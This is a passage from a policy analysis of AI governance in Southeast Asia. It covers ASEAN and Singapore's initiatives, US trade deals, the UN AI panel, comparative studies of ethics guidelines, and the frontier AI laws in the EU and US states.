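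Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, plans to align ASEAN members' approaches to AI governance in 2027 and invest in shared resources, including language models and governance toolkits, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). Most of Teo's speech was about helping small businesses use AI, though, and she warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty" in which every country tries to own its own chips and models.

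The payments comparison also has a limit. Banks wanted the links because customers wanted to pay by phone while travelling, but a frontier developer gains little from a new testing requirement in a region where it can already sell without one.

Other trade agreements overlap with the pact, and much of the influence in them runs into ASEAN from outside. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam belong to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose digital chapter predates generative AI and has no AI rules. China and ASEAN signed an upgraded free trade agreement in October 2025 with a chapter on the digital economy and plans to cooperate on AI. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation* (Pitlo, 2026), a column for Chinese state media. Pitlo argues that the pact and the upgraded agreement complement each other, and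 stresses how much of the region's digital infrastructure Chinese companies have built.

### American trade deals

The United States has used trade talks to limit what Southeast Asian governments can require of American technology companies. In an October 2025 agreement, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. It also agreed not to make them hand over source code or other proprietary technology as a condition of doing business. Malaysia must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement would jeopardise essential American interests.

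The clause on technology matters most for AI. Malaysia is drafting an AI bill, and officials might want the authority to inspect a powerful model before its release. American trade agreements have often allowed regulators to see source code for a specific investigation. A rule that every developer must let regulators inspect its model before selling it in Malaysia would be much harder to defend, and American companies could cite the treaty against it.

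Indonesia's commitments concern data protection law itself. In a joint statement in July 2025, it promised to recognise the United States as a country with adequate data protection under Indonesian law, to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data there. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and many countries would have trouble calling its protection adequate. Recognition would remove one of the few points at which Indonesian law applies to every message a user types into a chatbot run on American servers.

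Both deals depended on the threat of tariffs. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of those tariffs did not authorise them. This weakened the threat, but the president can still impose tariffs under other laws. A government that wants to keep its access to the American market has reason to be careful even if a particular clause never takes effect.

### The United Nations

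The UN gives small countries a say in AI governance that their market size would not. In August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members and is to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The dialogue is an annual meeting open to all governments, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

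Panel members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. This limit keeps the United States and China from filling the panel with their own researchers and leaves most places for people from countries without frontier developers. One member is Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

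A large majority of countries voted for the panel, but the government with the most authority over the leading developers did not. The panel can describe the evidence but may not prescribe policy, the dialogue cannot bind anyone, and neither body covers military AI. The panel may still have some influence, since governments that lack testing bodies will rely on its reports to decide which risks to worry about. Singapore and other signatories of September's call on frontier AI want a stronger UN institution, which would need the support of the United States and China.

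### What comparisons of AI policies found

Researchers have tried to trace influence by comparing texts. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and coded each for its principles. Five principles appeared in more than half: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84, and the texts differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Hardly any of the guidelines came from Africa or Latin America.

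Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with 200 documents and found 17 principles. About two-thirds of the documents came from North America and Western Europe, and nearly all were non-binding.

In 2026, Chadwick and colleagues compared ASEAN's AI principles with texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and APEC. They found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and human oversight, and judged that ASEAN's strategy generally follows the global frameworks. But the emphasis differs. UNESCO and the UN say more about human rights and sustainability, the OECD gives a clearer structure for managing risk throughout a system's life, and ASEAN stresses compatibility between members and voluntary cooperation. Chadwick and colleagues warn that human rights and accountability could stay too abstract in ASEAN's version.

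These studies are good at finding agreement between guides but poor at showing which guide influenced which. If two guides both recommend transparency, one may have copied the other, both may have copied a third, or the idea may be obvious enough to have arisen independently. Shared examples, such as the rejected borrower in both Singapore's framework and ASEAN's guide, are better evidence of copying.

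Publication dates also help show who influenced whom, but they can mislead. Singapore published its Model Framework in January 2019, four months before the OECD adopted its AI principles, but Yeong Zee Kin, the official who led work on the framework, also sat on the OECD's expert group. Ideas probably went both ways, through people who met several times a year. This gave Singapore real influence on the wording of global principles, perhaps the most it has had. But the OECD's principles, like Singapore's, leave developers free to decide whether and how to apply them.

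### What binds frontier developers now

The rules that the leading developers must follow come from Europe and a few American states.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Document models; for those with systemic risk, also test them, reduce risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents |
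| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Many developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code of practice that shows how to comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

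The American state laws have smaller fines. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first offence in New York, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford. The laws work mainly through publication, because a developer that breaks its own published framework has made a false promise in public. Illinois goes further by requiring developers to hire auditors, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes this duty as the first of its kind in a state law.

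These laws meet Bradford's conditions unusually well. Most of the leading developers are based in California, so they cannot avoid its law by leaving a market. A user in Jakarta can also read any framework a developer publishes, and a test run to meet European or Californian rules covers the same model that Indonesians use. Rules that Southeast Asia had no part in writing therefore give it some protection, but Californian officials have no particular reason to ask whether a model is safe to use in Khmer.

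South Korea's law also imposes safety duties on models above a computing threshold higher than the EU's, but the responsible ministry concluded in early 2026 that no model met the test.

### Has any developer changed a frontier model because of ASEAN or Singapore?

No published case shows a developer changing how it tests a frontier model, or delaying or limiting the model's release, because of an ASEAN or Singaporean instrument. By contrast, in December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with California's law, days before the law took effect, and named the law as the reason.

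Anthropic's work with Singapore in 2024 comes closest. The company tested its models with IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation in English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, on topics that matter to Singaporeans, so Singapore did affect what a leading developer tested. Anthropic described the project as a way to learn about red teaming across languages and cultures. But it joined voluntarily, the work concerned cultural harms more than dangerous abilities, and the company did not report holding back or altering a release as a result.

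The other possible examples of influence abroad are weaker. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, which may have helped push X to restrict the chatbot's image tools, but they acted under national rules that were not based on ASEAN's guide. Singapore tested models with other governments in 2025 but did not publish the models' names, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer fixed anything afterwards.

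A developer could have fixed a model's weakness in Malay or Tamil after one of Singapore's exercises without announcing it. Developers rarely explain why they added a particular test, and Singapore's officials prefer quiet cooperation to public orders. But Singapore would have had good reason to publicize such a fix, since it has spent years arguing that voluntary cooperation works, and its announcements tend to list the companies that took part and the problems that testers found.
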